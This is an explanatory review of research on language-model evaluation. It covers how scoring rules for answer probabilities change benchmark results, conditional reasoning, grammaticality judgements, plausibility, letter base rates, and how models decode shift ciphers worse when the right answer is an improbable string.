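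Llama 3.1 70B's scores fell sharply, to slightly above chance, when the researchers replaced the content words in four constructions with invented ones, as in "The rom gorped the blickit to the dax". That sentence comes from a 2006 experiment in which people could still infer from the pattern roughly what kind of event was taking place. The drop suggests that the model had relied heavily on what it had learned about the ordinary words, but the comparison with people is loose because they answered different questions. The researchers did not test GPT-5 on this version, so it is unclear whether stronger models share the weakness.

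### What people mean by "if"

Some failures do extend to the leading models of late 2025. In *Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models*, Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues (2026) studied sentences with "if", whose meaning often depends on more than their form. If Mary says, "If Paul mows the lawn, he will get €50", most people assume that he won't get the money if he doesn't mow it. If she says, "If John is hungry, there is pizza in the oven", the pizza is presumably there whether he is hungry or not.

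The researchers gave such sentences to 313 people and 25 models in Catalan, English, Italian and Spanish. The models ranged from small open ones such as Falcon 7B to GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. In the critical items, the condition was false. For example, the lawn had not been mowed, and the question was whether, based on what Mary had said, Paul got the money. The expected answer was no for sentences like the one about the lawn and yes for sentences like the one about the pizza.

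People gave the expected answer 88% of the time for the lawn type and 57% for the pizza type. Models did about as well as people on control items, where the condition was true, but much worse on the critical ones. Most of them applied a single reading to both types of sentence:

- Twelve models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, followed the rules of formal logic. In logic, "if P, then Q" leaves Q open when P is false. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected answer to 11.1% of the lawn type and 2.8% of the pizza type.
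- Eight models, including GPT-4o-mini and Llama 3.3 70B, treated every "if" as "only if". Llama 3.3 gave the expected answer to 97.2% of the lawn type and 16.7% of the pizza type.

The results were similar in all four languages. Models that specialise in reasoning did no better on average than general-purpose ones, and neither open access nor the type of network made a significant difference.

A model that applies one reading to both types of sentence fails a sensitivity test. But the scores do not reliably show which models understood more. Llama 3.3 had the highest accuracy of the 25 models, mainly because the "only if" reading happens to give the expected answer for half of the critical items. GPT-5 scored much lower, although its approach is logically sound, since Mary's words do not strictly rule out that Paul got €50 for something else.

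The failures of GPT-5 and the other models in its group also don't look like word association or dependence on familiar wording. These models interpreted the wording literally, whereas people consider what the speaker meant. The phrase "based on what Mary says" may have encouraged the literal reading, and people often didn't give the expected answer about the pizza either.

Morosi and colleagues collected the models' answers in October and November 2025. Developers have since released newer models, so the finding may not hold for them. A follow-up study could ask models what Mary probably meant by her remark. If a model then distinguished the lawn example from the pizza example, its earlier answers would reflect how it interpreted the question rather than an inability to draw the inference.

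## When the more probable sentence wins

In most of the tests of rare constructions, researchers checked whether the model assigned a higher probability to the right string than to the wrong one, rather than asking the model questions. But a string can be more probable because it is short, because its words are common, or because people often write similar things. A model can therefore pass such a test without using the meaning, or fail it even though the meaning affected its probabilities.

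Holtzman, West and colleagues (2021), in *Surface Form Competition*, were mainly concerned with undeserved failures. In one of their examples, the question is what a human who wants to submerge himself in water should use, and the options are "coffee cup", "whirlpool bath", "cup" and "puddle". A model may put most of its probability on "bathtub", a sensible answer that isn't listed. Because probabilities must add up to 1, this leaves less for "whirlpool bath", and a more common string such as "cup" can score higher. Similarly, GPT-3 rated "USA" above "Canada" as the most populous country in North America, but rated "Canada" higher when "U.S. of A." replaced "USA".

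### Three corrections

The raw score of an answer y to a question x is the sum of its tokens' log-probabilities, which tends to favour short answers. Length normalisation divides this sum by the number of tokens, T:

length-normalised score = (1/T) × Σ log p(yᵢ | x, y₁, …, yᵢ₋₁)

If a one-token answer has a log-probability of −3 and a four-token answer has −8, the short answer has the higher raw score, but the long one has the higher normalised score, because it averages −2 per token. Normalising can overcorrect, however. In "the United States of America", the last tokens are almost certain given the first ones, so they raise the average without being evidence that the answer is right.

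The syntactic log-odds ratio, or SLOR, also removes the effect of word frequency. For a sentence of N words:

SLOR = (1/N) × [log p(sentence) − Σ log p(word)]

Here p(word) is the word's overall frequency in text. Suppose two six-word sentences have log-probabilities of −30 and −36, and the frequencies of their words alone would give −42 and −54. The first sentence has the higher raw score, but the second has the higher SLOR score, 3 compared with 2. The second sentence's raw score was low because its words are rare, but the model gave those words a higher probability in context than their frequencies alone would. Scivetti and colleagues used this correction in their tests of "let alone".

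The last correction subtracts the answer's log-probability without the question:

corrected score = log p(answer | question) − log p(answer | no question)

| Answer | With the question | Without the question | Corrected score |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | −4 | −3 | −1 |
| B | −6 | −9 | +3 |

A has the higher raw score because it is about seven times as probable as B when the model is given the question. But B has the higher corrected score, because adding the question makes B about 20 times more probable and A less probable.

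To estimate an option's probability without the question, Holtzman and colleagues still gave the model a short piece of text that suits the task, such as "because" when the options are possible causes. They kept this text because they found that a model's estimates for isolated strings vary wildly. They call the resulting score domain conditional pointwise mutual information.

Bayes' rule gives another way to see why this correction is fair:

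log [p(answer | question) / p(answer)] = log [p(question | answer) / p(question)]

Because the probability of the question does not depend on the option, ranking the options by the corrected score is the same as ranking them by how probable each one makes the question. The string being scored is always the same, so no option ranks higher merely because its own wording is probable. WinoGrande is usually scored on the same principle, by comparing how probable each option makes the words after the blank.

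How much the choice of rule matters is clear from the results for the largest GPT-3 model, from 2020:

| Benchmark | Options per item | Answer alone, no question | Raw score | Length-normalised | Question-free score subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenBookQA (science) | 4 | 10.6% | 33.2% | 43.8% | 58.0% |
| CommonsenseQA | 5 | 16.3% | 61.0% | 57.4% | 66.7% |
| COPA (causes and effects) | 2 | 56.0% | 85.2% | 82.8% | 89.2% |
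| ARC-Easy (school science) | 4 | 36.2% | 73.5% | 67.0% | 63.3% |
| HellaSwag (what happens next) | 4 | 43.5% | 57.6% | 77.2% | 53.5% |

On OpenBookQA, the same model gained 25 points from a change in how its answers were scored. The answer-only column helps explain why. Picking the most probable string without the question gave 10.6% accuracy, far below the 25% expected from guessing, so the right answers there tend to be improbable strings, and using the raw score lowered the model's accuracy. On HellaSwag, the same procedure gave 43.5%. The right endings there tend to be more probable even without the story, so subtracting that advantage lowers accuracy.

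The lower HellaSwag score may be the better measure of how much the model drew on the story, but a developer would rather advertise the length-normalised score, which is almost 24 points higher. Anyone comparing two models on such a benchmark needs to know that the same rule produced both scores and that nobody chose it after seeing which rule gave the best result.

### Message and grammaticality

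These corrections deal with length and wording, but some sentences are improbable because of what they say. Hu, Wilcox and colleagues (2025), in *What Can String Probability Tell Us About Grammaticality?*, separate the two influences. They imagine that a writer has a message m in mind and either expresses it grammatically (g = 1) or makes a mistake (g = 0). The probability of a string s is then:

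P(s) = Σ (over m and g) P(s | m, g) × P(g | m) × P(m)

They assume that mistakes are rare, that they are about equally rare for all messages, and that an ungrammatical sentence is usually a near miss for a grammatical one. For two sentences with the same message, one of them containing a single error, this gives approximately:

log P(grammatical sentence) ≈ log P(m)

log P(ungrammatical sentence) ≈ log P(m) + log ε + constant

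ε is the small probability of a mistake. Subtracting one line from the other removes log P(m), so the difference depends on the error and no longer on the message. This is the case for minimal pairs, and it holds even if the message is bizarre.

When the two sentences in a pair express different messages, the ungrammatical one can be more probable in real text. People write about "he" far more often than about anyone called Cordelia, so a model should find "He went to the store" more probable than "Cordelia went to the store". If "herself" is added to both sentences, only the one about Cordelia is still grammatical. But if writers expressed the message about "he" 1,000 times as often and mistakenly wrote "herself" once in every 100 of those sentences, "He went to the store herself" would be ten times as probable as the grammatical sentence. A model that matched real text perfectly would then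 get the item wrong. GPT-2 made this type of error when it gave "The moon emerge" a higher probability than "The moons emerge", presumably because people seldom write about more than one moon.

Hu and colleagues derived three predictions and tested them on about 280,000 sentence pairs in English and Chinese, using two base models for each language. The English models were GPT-2 and Llama 3 70B.

- Within minimal pairs, the probabilities of the grammatical and ungrammatical sentences should rise and fall together, because the message affects both. They did, strongly, and the link was generally weaker in pairs whose sentences differed more in meaning.
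- The gap in log-probability within a pair should match the gap in how acceptable people find the two sentences. The gaps were correlated in both languages. In English, the correlation also weakened as the sentences' meanings diverged, but the researchers found no clear evidence of this in Chinese.
- If one mixes sentences from many pairs together, probability should do a poor job of separating the grammatical ones from the rest. It did. No score, corrected or not, had an AUC above 0.75. The AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen grammatical sentence outscores a randomly chosen ungrammatical one, so 0.5 means no separation and 1 means perfect separation.

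The third result answers an objection from the linguists Evelina Leivada, Vittoria Dentella and Fritz Günther. They argue that people can judge a sentence by itself, so a model that knows grammar should have a probability threshold that separates grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. No such threshold can exist for raw probability. The probabilities of all strings add up to 1, so only a limited number of strings can be more probable than any given ungrammatical string. But English has no longest sentence, so the number of grammatical sentences is unlimited. Some of them must be less probable than the ungrammatical string, however well the model knows the grammar.

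This argument doesn't apply to corrected scores, which need not fall as sentences get longer. The two best, SLOR and the length-normalised score, still had AUCs of at most 0.75, while the models got about 80% of ordinary minimal pairs right. Both figures measure how often a grammatical sentence scores higher than an ungrammatical one, so the advantage of careful pairing over the best corrections looks fairly modest. The comparison is rough because the mixed set also included sentences that didn't come from pairs.

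In tests of meaning, two sentences that differ in plausibility express different messages, so P(m) no longer cancels in the decomposition and is most of what the test measures. But P(m) is the probability that someone writes the message, and people write about dragons more than about many possible events. A higher P(m) therefore doesn't always mean that the message is more plausible.

### The Sherlock Holmes task

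Earlier studies had found that models usually give possible events a higher probability than impossible ones. A typical pair of sentences describes a teacher buying a laptop and a laptop buying a teacher. The possible event is also an ordinary one, so a model could give it a higher probability because it is familiar. In *Not quite Sherlock Holmes*, Michaelov, Estacio and colleagues (2025) separated possibility from two cues that usually accompany it. One is typicality, or how ordinary the event is, and the other is relatedness, or how closely the last important word is connected with the rest of the sentence.

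They took their sentences from experiments on human readers. One English set begins "The cure for the disease was discovered by the" and ends in five ways:

| Ending | Possible? | Typical? | Related to the context? |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor | yes | yes | yes |
| patient | yes | no | yes |
| guest | yes | no | no |
| medication | no | no | yes |
| stamp | no | no | no |

All the impossible sentences give an object a role that only a living thing can fill. Each comparison used 154 English pairs or 57 Mandarin pairs, and a model was correct on a pair if it gave the possible sentence the higher probability. The researchers say they tested 35 base models, but their tables list 40. The results below are for three of these models on the English pairs, and the endings above label each type of comparison.

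| Possible against impossible | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B | Gemma 2 9B |
|---|---|---|---|
| doctor / stamp | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| doctor / medication | 98.1% | 97.4% | 93.5% |
| patient / stamp | 97.4% | 94.8% | 97.4% |
| patient / medication | 79.4% | 79.4% | 72.9% |
| guest / stamp | 79.4% | 77.4% | 74.8% |
| guest / medication | 31.0% | 38.7% | 16.8% |

In the hardest comparison, the possible ending is unrelated to the context and the impossible one is related. Models usually assigned a higher probability to "the car was given a parking ticket by the brake" than to the same sentence with "explorer". Every model scored below 50% on these English pairs, from 16.8% to 42.6%. The Mandarin pairs included an impossible sentence in which a student baffles a maths problem, and the 25 models trained on Mandarin scored from 22.4% to 50%. There were only 57 Mandarin pairs, so a score of around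 40% could easily result from guessing, and the English results are the stronger evidence.

The full table shows that possibility, or something closely tied to it, also affected the models' probabilities, though relatedness had more influence when the two conflicted. A model that used only relatedness would score 100% on patient against stamp and 0% on guest against medication. It would score about 50% on patient against medication and on guest against stamp, where the two endings are about equally related to the context. Llama 3.1 8B scored 79.4% on each of these last two comparisons.

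Michaelov and colleagues compared uncorrected sentence probabilities, so word frequency could have distorted the results. They checked this with a regression on the English items, using the relatedness, typicality and frequency of both endings. All three improved the fit, frequency the most, but relatedness still had a clear effect after controlling for frequency. Subtracting the log-probability that the ending has without the context probably wouldn't remove this effect, since a sentence about a car makes "brake" more likely. But the correction might well change how far below 50% the models fall.

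Larger models did no better on the hardest pairs. The researchers tested ten sizes of Pythia, from 14 million to 12 billion parameters, at 20 points in their training. Before training, the largest model got 45.8% of these pairs right, which is close to chance. After training it got 29.0%, and the smallest got 29.7%. Over the same training, the largest model's accuracy on doctor against medication rose from 42.6% to 92.3%. The researchers suggest that the problem may even get worse as developers train models on more data. That extrapolates far beyond these results, because no model in the study had more than 14 billion parameters and all date from 2024 or earlier.

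The choice of human comparison also matters. People rated the impossible English sentences as less plausible than the possible ones, so they would probably do well if asked to choose between them. But reading experiments show that related words also influence what people expect. After a story about visiting an art museum, readers who reach "waiting in a long" anticipate "painting" more than "toothbrush", although neither makes sense. A model's probability for the next word seems closer to this kind of expectation than to a considered judgement. The test is therefore good evidence that relatedness affects a model's predictions, but weaker evidence that the model can't tell a possible event from an impossible one.

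### When the cues don't conflict

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, got a more favourable result from probabilities. They wrote 70 items like "baking a cake inside", each with a probable ending (an oven), an improbable one (an airfryer), an impossible one (a freezer) and an inconceivable one (a sigh). Baking a cake in a freezer would break the laws of physics but is still imaginable, while baking one inside a sigh makes no sense in any world.

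The researchers used length-normalised probabilities and controlled for how often each ending occurs in text. In all five neural models, from GPT-2 to Llama 3 70B, average probability fell at every step from probable to inconceivable. A program that only counts word sequences in a collection of 2.6 trillion tokens did not separate the four categories. The neural models must therefore have used more than records of which words follow which.

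The models may still have used relatedness. An oven, an airfryer and a freezer all belong in a kitchen, and a sigh doesn't. Counts of exact sequences can't capture such loose associations, so the counting program's failure doesn't rule out that the models relied on them. Hu, Sosa and Ullman did not design their items to set relatedness against possibility, which is probably why their results differ so much from those of the Sherlock Holmes task.

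### Looking inside the model

A model might represent the difference between possible and impossible events even when its output probabilities don't reflect it. Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for such a representation in models' internal activations. They used much the same method that Bertolazzi and colleagues used for validity and plausibility, but with matched pairs, such as an improbable sentence and an inconceivable one. They subtracted the inconceivable sentence's activations from the improbable one's, then averaged the differences over many pairs to get a direction, v. In a new pair, they classified the sentence with the higher value of r · v as the improbable one, where r is the sentence's activations.

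The researchers built the directions from the items about cakes and sighs and tested them on other datasets. One was the set of English sentences on which the Sherlock Holmes task is based. They class the impossible events in that set as inconceivable. In models with at least 2 billion parameters, the directions on average matched or beat sentence probability for every pair of categories, across models and datasets. On the pairs in which a related word makes the sentence impossible, the directions were reliable, while probability was, in their words, "systematically misled".

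This is strong evidence against the claim that models lack the distinction. In those pairs, the wrong sentence is the one with the more closely related words, so a direction that only tracked relatedness would have failed on them. The directions also had to generalize from sentences that put abstract nouns in impossible places to sentences in which objects do what only people can do.

Gemma 2 9B got only 16.8% of the hardest English pairs right in the Sherlock Holmes task. Lepori and colleagues predicted what share of people would call an event possible, using either the model's directions or its sentence probabilities.

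| Someone is about to… | Prediction from directions | Prediction from probability | People |
|---|---|---|---|
| clean a car | 99% | 70% | 100% |
| clean a road | 94% | 62% | 97% |
| clean a cloud | 9% | 57% | 5% |
| stay awake for 5 days | 67% | 63% | 53% |
| stay awake for 5 years | 25% | 60% | 5% |

The researchers picked these examples as illustrations, but across three datasets the directions also predicted people's answers better than probability did. Results for models with fewer than 2 billion parameters were mixed, and probability was sometimes the better predictor.

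The researchers used labelled examples to find the directions, which may not affect what the models write, since a network's activations can contain information it doesn't use. To test this, the researchers added the directions to the activations of two models as they generated text. Asked to continue "Someone fixed the car with a", Gemma 2 2B normally suggested a hammer or a screwdriver. With the inconceivable direction added, it suggested a smile or a team. Other attempts failed. For example, Llama 3.2 3B still had someone hit the ball with a bat. The researchers call this evidence preliminary, and adding anything to a network's activations will often make its output stranger.

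The two studies are compatible because the models contain information that distinguishes impossible events from unlikely ones, but their next-word probabilities reflect it imperfectly. The test based on probability therefore underestimates what a model has learned. The probabilities matter more to someone who uses the text the model writes, although "guest" and "medication" are both so much less likely than "doctor" that the model would seldom write either.

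### Taking the context away

Elazar and colleagues looked for cues in Winograd schemas by deleting parts of each sentence that a reader needs to find the answer. The same control can show whether a model assigns a higher probability to one of two strings even without that information.

Pasternak (2026) used this control in a study of emphasis, *Prompts and probabilities in the linguistic assessment of language models*. If the question is "Who did Phil give a book to?", the natural reply is "Phil gave a book to the SENATOR", and "Phil gave a BOOK to the senator" sounds odd. Both sentences are fine, and only the question makes the first one better. Pasternak wrote 282 such pairs, marked the emphasis in eight ways, including capitals, bold and italics, and tested 17 open models from the Gemma 4, Qwen3 and Qwen3.5 families.

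A model could do well by learning which words usually carry emphasis. Nouns, for example, carry it more often than "the". Without the context, a model can only choose using preferences like this, and it should score 50% if the pairs are balanced. The larger models scored slightly but significantly higher, so the pairs contain a bias. Accuracy was far higher with the context, so most of the models' success must have depended on it.

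Holtzman and colleagues subtract the context-free score on every item, whereas Pasternak uses it to check the test as a whole. The check is easier to interpret because it leaves the original scores unchanged and shows how much a preference for the more probable sentence could have contributed to them. But it doesn't identify which items a model got right for the wrong reason.

Pasternak also asked the models directly which of the two sentences, A or B, was better. To cancel any preference for one letter, each pair appeared in both orders. A model was right if:

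log p("A" | good sentence is A) + log p("B" | good sentence is B) > log p("A" | good sentence is B) + log p("B" | good sentence is A)

Each side contains one "A" and one "B", so if a model always adds the same amount to the log-probability of "A", that amount cancels out.

All 17 models beat chance when Pasternak compared the sentences' probabilities. When asked to choose between the sentences, the smaller models did worse, but some of the larger ones did much better. Gemma 4 31B reached 95.3% with one wording of the instructions and 91.7% with another, well above its score from probabilities. Pasternak's explanation is that models seldom write emphasis that nobody asked for, so both sentences are improbable and the comparison is less clear. This matters less when a model only has to read the emphasis.

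To test the explanation, Pasternak replaced the usual markers with random symbols, as in "Lucy only $:#swam#:$ yesterday". Accuracy fell under both methods, but more for sentence probabilities. Asking the model to choose was significantly better in 12 of the 34 combinations of model and instructions, up from 5. Sentence probability can therefore understate how well recent models use context, at least when the sentences are unlike the text they normally produce. Asking for a yes-or-no verdict on one sentence at a time worked worse than either method, and gave results close to chance with the random symbols.

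### A preference for one letter

In a multiple-choice test like MMLU, the strings are often the letters A to D. They are equally long, but a model may still assign one a higher base-rate probability, regardless of the question, much as a student might always guess A when unsure. Moore, Roberts and colleagues (2024), in *The Base-Rate Effect on LLM Benchmark Performance*, found that these base rates differ significantly and affect MMLU scores.

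The effect of such a habit on a score depends on the answer key. Suppose a model knows the answers to 60% of the items and chooses A for the rest. If A is right for a quarter of the items it doesn't know, it scores 70%, the same as if it had guessed at random. With the same knowledge, it scores 100% if someone moves all the right answers to A, and 60% if they all move to D. With a balanced key, the habit doesn't show in the total score, but it still makes questions whose answer is A look easier than they are.

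One can measure the base rates by giving the model the test format without a question and recording the probability of each letter. Subtracting the logs of these probabilities applies the earlier correction to letters. Another approach avoids scoring letters. Pham (2025), in *Truth Behind the Scene*, gives a prompt that names one option at a time and ends "is the most". The score is the probability that the next word is "correct", so all options are compared on the same word. Pham had not yet tested this prompt, which also urges the model to rely on misleading cues. But Moore and colleagues, who include Pham, found that what they call counterfactual prompting reduced the base-rate effect sufficiently. They also propose Nvr-X-MMLU, a variant of MMLU meant to separate subject knowledge from test-taking skill.

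All of these corrections require a fixed set of strings whose probabilities researchers can adjust and compare. There is no such set when a model writes its own answer, so it can still give a common wrong answer instead of a rarer correct one.

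## Tasks with one right answer that is an improbable string

To test whether a model that writes its own answers favours common strings, researchers can choose a task in which a rule determines the right answer and vary how ordinary that answer is. A model that applies the rule should do equally well whether the answer is a normal sentence or a jumble of words.

### Predicting errors from the training task

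Tom McCoy, who also led the HANS study, has built a research programme on this idea. McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2023), in *Embers of Autoregression*, reason about models much as biologists reason about animals. One of their examples is a bird called Clark's nutcracker, which depends on finding seeds that it buried months earlier. It does better on tests of spatial memory than a related jay that relies less on buried seeds. For a language model, the corresponding pressure is the need to predict the next word of internet text, which is called autoregression. The researchers expected it to leave traces even in tasks that have nothing to do with prediction, and they distinguished three:

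- Task probability is how often text illustrates the task. A model should do worse on a rare task than on a common one of equal difficulty.
- Output probability is how likely the right answer is as a piece of text. A model should do worse when the answer is an unlikely string.
- Input probability is how likely the text is that the model has to work on. This should matter least, because a model that has learned a task can usually apply it to new inputs.

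McCoy and colleagues predict that some tasks and answers are harder for models than others, not that models are incapable of the hard ones. They therefore mostly used simple prompts, although they knew that better prompts would raise the scores. They also picked tasks on which the models of the time made mistakes, since a model that gets everything right shows no differences.

### Decoding a shift cipher

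A shift cipher replaces each letter with the one a fixed number of places later in the alphabet. With a shift of 13, known as rot-13, "Stay here!" becomes "Fgnl urer!". To decode it, a reader moves each letter back 13 places, wrapping from A to Z, so that "Fgnl" becomes "Stay". The procedure is the same whatever the message says.

The researchers took 100 sentences from a news site, such as "Are they now building a bridge of their own?" For a second set, they had a program replace some words with unlikely but grammatical ones, which turned this sentence into "Are dogs yet climbing a jungle of their own?" For a third, they shuffled all but the first and last words of each sentence in the second set, which produced "Are their jungle of dogs a yet climbing own?" They then encoded all three sets in rot-13 and asked models to decode them.

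GPT-4, the leading model of 2023, decoded 51% of the ordinary sentences and 13% of the jumbled ones. This is a large gap, but scoring whole sentences magnifies small differences in accuracy per letter. A model that decoded each letter of a 50-letter message correctly 98.7% of the time, independently, would get about half of such messages right. At 96% per letter, it would get 13% right.

To test task probability, the researchers encoded the ordinary sentences with each of the 25 possible shifts. GPT-4 scored 82% with a shift of 1, 76% with a shift of 3, about 50% with a shift of 13 and below 3% with every other shift. Shifts of 1, 3 and 13 are also the most common in C4, a large collection of web text. People use a shift of 1 to explain how the cipher works, Julius Caesar used 3, and online forums use 13 to hide spoilers. A shift of 2 is no harder than a shift of 3, yet GPT-4 scored 2% on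 it, so difficulty can't explain the pattern. Frequency doesn't fully explain it, since 13 is by far the most common shift in C4 but GPT-4 did better with 1 and 3. The researchers suggest that GPT-4's training text may have differed from C4.

A journal version, *Embers of autoregression show how large language models are shaped* (2024), added results for Claude 3, Llama 3 and Gemini 1.0. Claude 3 did well on some rare shifts, which suggests it had learned a more general method, but its accuracy still rose sharply at a shift of 13.

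### Sorting, acronyms and other tasks

GPT-4 showed similar differences on other tasks in the 2023 study:

| Task | Common task or probable answer | Accuracy | Rare task or improbable answer | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reverse a list of words | Ordinary sentence | 97% | Jumbled words | 53% |
| Swap each "a", "an" or "the" with the word before it | Ordinary sentence | 83% | Jumbled words | 2% |
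| Join the first letters of seven words | Common word | 76% | Rare word | 67% |
| Join one letter from each of seven words | First letters | 76% | Second letters | 3% |
| Sort words | Alphabetical order | 80% | Reverse alphabetical order | 32% |
| Apply a formula to a number | (9/5)x + 32 | 33% | (7/5)x + 31 | 0% |

The first formula in the last row converts Celsius to Fahrenheit, so examples of it are common on web pages, while the second has no particular use.

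Alphabetical order comes up about 150 times as often in C4 as reverse alphabetical order, while ascending and descending numerical order come up about equally often. GPT-4 scored 82% when sorting numbers in ascending order and 80% in descending order, so it evidently had no general problem with sorting backwards.

Input probability had little or no effect on most tasks, as the researchers had predicted. GPT-4 encoded 21% of ordinary sentences correctly in rot-13 and 11% of improbable ones, and GPT-3.5 showed no significant difference. The clear exception was a task asking for the birthdays of public figures. A birthday can't be worked out from a rule, so a model must have read about the person.

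### How a noisy decoder goes wrong

McCoy and colleagues derive their predictions from Bayes' rule. Given an encoded message, the probability of each possible decoding is:

P(output | input) ∝ P(input | output) × P(output)

P(output) is the prior, or how probable the decoded sentence is before anyone looks at the encoded message. P(input | output) is the likelihood, or how well the encoded message fits that sentence. In rot-13, only one sentence fits. Its likelihood is 1 and every other sentence's is 0, so the prior makes no difference.

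A model that has learned the cipher imperfectly will also give some likelihood to wrong sentences. Suppose that a common sentence is 1,000 times as probable beforehand as a rare one. The rare sentence is the right answer, and the model's noisy reading of the letters favours it 100 to 1. Then:

P(common | input) / P(rare | input) = 1,000 × (1/100) = 10

The common sentence is still 10 times as probable as the correct one, so the model gives the wrong answer even though the evidence it extracted favored the right one.

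The same arithmetic predicts that a model's wrong answers will mostly differ very little from the right one. If each letter on which two sentences differ favours the right one 100 to 1, two such letters favour it 10,000 to 1, which is enough for the right sentence to win even though it is rare. McCoy and colleagues tested this by changing one word in each ordinary sentence to a similar but unlikely word. When the right answer mentioned people building a bridge of their "owl", GPT-4 wrote "own". It also changed "otters" to "others" and "chanted" to "changed". Both GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 produced the more plausible sentence more often than the right one.

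When the shift is rare, the letters give a model hardly any evidence, so its answer should depend almost entirely on the prior. GPT-4's answers to messages encoded with a shift of 10 were often unrelated to the message. One was the start of Hamlet's "To be or not to be" speech, and another was a variation on "The quick brown fox jumps over the lazy dog."

A preference for common words does not explain some errors. GPT-4 decoded "This decision was influenced by the political climate of the time" as "This decryption was engineered by the programming language of the time", although "decryption" is a much rarer word than "decision". The instructions were about ciphers, and their vocabulary seems to have influenced the answer.

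McCoy and colleagues don't claim that a model actually calculates a prior and a likelihood, only that its behaviour should resemble that of a system that does. Liu, Arora and colleagues (2026), in *The Direction of Ignorance*, found something closer to a literal prior in open models from the Llama, Qwen, Gemma and Pythia families. A single direction in the weights that produce a model's output encodes how common each token is in text. The researchers could therefore split any prediction into two parts:

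p(token | context) ∝ (frequency of the token)^λ × (support from the context)

When λ is 1, the model uses the full frequency prior, and when it is 0, frequency has no influence. In Llama models, λ fell as a passage went on and supplied more information, but stayed high when the researchers shuffled the passage. It was generally lower in larger models, and lower in reasoning models than in the base models they came from. This supports the idea that models rely on a prior when their predictions are uncertain. But λ measures only the influence of single-token frequency, which can't explain why jumbled sentences are harder than unjumbled ones made from the same words.

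### Writing out the steps

A model that decodes one letter at a time has less need to guess. In *Deciphering the Factors Influencing the Efficacy of Chain-of-Thought*, Prabhakar, Griffiths and McCoy (2024) had GPT-4 decode single seven-letter words written in shift ciphers, from common words such as "mariner" to nonsense such as "xcbrouw". When GPT-4 answered directly, its accuracy was zero for most shifts. When it wrote out each letter, its accuracy averaged 32% and ranged from 26% to 70% depending on how probable the word was.

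Accuracy also jumped at a shift of 13, which suggests that GPT-4 had memorised that familiar cipher. Otherwise, accuracy mostly fell as the shift grew, then rose again from 20 to 25. A shift of 25 is the same as a shift of one in the other direction, so the model seems to have counted in the shorter direction and made more mistakes the further it had to count. Prabhakar and colleagues conclude that GPT-4 combined memorisation with a noisy, probabilistic kind of genuine reasoning. Claude 3 and Llama 3.1 showed similar trends.

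They also gave GPT-4 an equivalent task with sequences of numbers instead of letters, and its performance was almost perfect. So it could do the underlying arithmetic. An arbitrary sequence of numbers is also an improbable string, but this result is consistent with the Bayesian account, because the prior has little influence on the answer if the model is almost certain of each number.

McCoy, Yao and colleagues (2024) tested the reasoning model o1-preview in *When a language model is optimized for reasoning*. On the rot-13 task, its accuracy was 92% for the most probable messages and 47% for the least probable. It did much better than earlier models on several tasks, but improbable answers were still harder for it.

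The difference between common and rare tasks almost disappeared in the first tests. For example, o1-preview got 100% of first-letter acronyms right and 99.9% of second-letter ones. Scores this high can hide a difference, so the researchers made two of the tasks harder. When every word in a list began with "i", o1-preview was substantially better at sorting the list in alphabetical order than in reverse. On shift ciphers, it did about equally well with shifts of 13 and 12 when the messages were ordinary sentences, but better with 13 when the messages were improbable.

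OpenAI hid o1-preview's reasoning but reported how many tokens it took. On all four tasks that varied the right answer's probability, the model tended to use more tokens when that answer was improbable. It also used far more for second-letter acronyms than for first-letter ones, although its scores on the two were nearly identical. On three other tasks, it used about the same number of tokens for the common and rare versions.

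The researchers suggest two causes for the remaining effect. The model may tend towards probable text as it writes its reasoning, or it may consider several lines of reasoning and select one that leads to a plausible-looking answer. They couldn't test either idea because they couldn't see the reasoning.

### Measurements on newer models

Later studies measure parts of the effect, mostly on models that developers have since replaced. In *Towards Contamination Resistant Benchmarks*, Musawi and Lu (2025) tested GPT-4o without external tools in December 2024, using 25 texts of English words and 25 of random nonsense words.

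| Shift | English words decoded | Nonsense words decoded |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 100% | 28% |
| 6 | 80% | 40% |
| 9 | 68% | 32% |

Musawi and Lu attribute the gap to contamination and suggest that the model had memorised the encoded forms of some English words. Memorisation may well have helped with a shift of 3, where the gap is largest, but it is a less convincing explanation for shifts of 6 and 9, which people seldom use. A prior that favours real words would produce a gap at every shift.

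*CipherBank* (Li, Pei and colleagues, 2025) asked models to infer a cipher from three examples of encoded and decoded text. The models often replaced a word with a synonym. Since synonyms usually have different letters, a model that writes one has probably decoded part of the message and guessed the rest from its meaning. The researchers then added noise to the 40 most predictable texts. Claude 3.5's accuracy fell from 59% to 25%, and o1-mini's fell from 24% to 6%, though the noise may also have made the texts harder in other ways.

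Rare shifts had largely stopped being a problem for ordinary words by early 2025. Chen, Huang and Chen (2026), in *Strategy-Induct*, tested o3-mini on all 25 shifts. When simply asked to work step by step, it decoded between 93.6% and 98.4% of the words, depending on how much reasoning the researchers allowed. But they used only the most probable group of words from Prabhakar and colleagues' test, so the result doesn't show how o3-mini would handle "xcbrouw".

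Newer models still seem to have more difficulty with unfamiliar tasks. In *A Small-Scale System for Autoregressive Program Synthesis Enabling Controlled Experimentation* (2026), GPT-5 used more tokens and was less accurate at working out what small programs would do when they were written in an unusual form than when they were in a standard one. However, this is evidence about improbable tasks rather than improbable answers.

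Code tools should remove much of the problem, because a decoding program treats "owl" and "own" alike. McCoy and colleagues noticed informally that GPT-4 did much better on their tasks when it ran code. The model still has to copy the message into the program correctly. *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* (2026) tested two models on copying a sequence into a tool call. Both copied exactly up to a few hundred items, then began to make errors. Such errors should be rare with short messages.

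No published study seems to have tested how the probability of the right answer affects the accuracy of a frontier model from 2025 or 2026, with or without code tools, so the current size of the effect is unknown. It may be negligible on short ciphers but still matter on longer or less familiar tasks, as it did for o1-preview when the tasks became harder.

### A broken rule or a reasonable guess

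These results look like a failure to follow instructions. The model is instructed to shift letters, and the plausibility of the message is irrelevant to that task, so a model whose accuracy depends on plausibility fails an invariance test. GPT-4's scores on different shifts are the best evidence for this reading. The answers were the same 100 sentences each time, so a preference for probable sentences can't explain why it scored 76% with a shift of 3 and 2% with a shift of 2. It had learned to decode a few familiar ciphers without learning a rule that it could apply to any shift.

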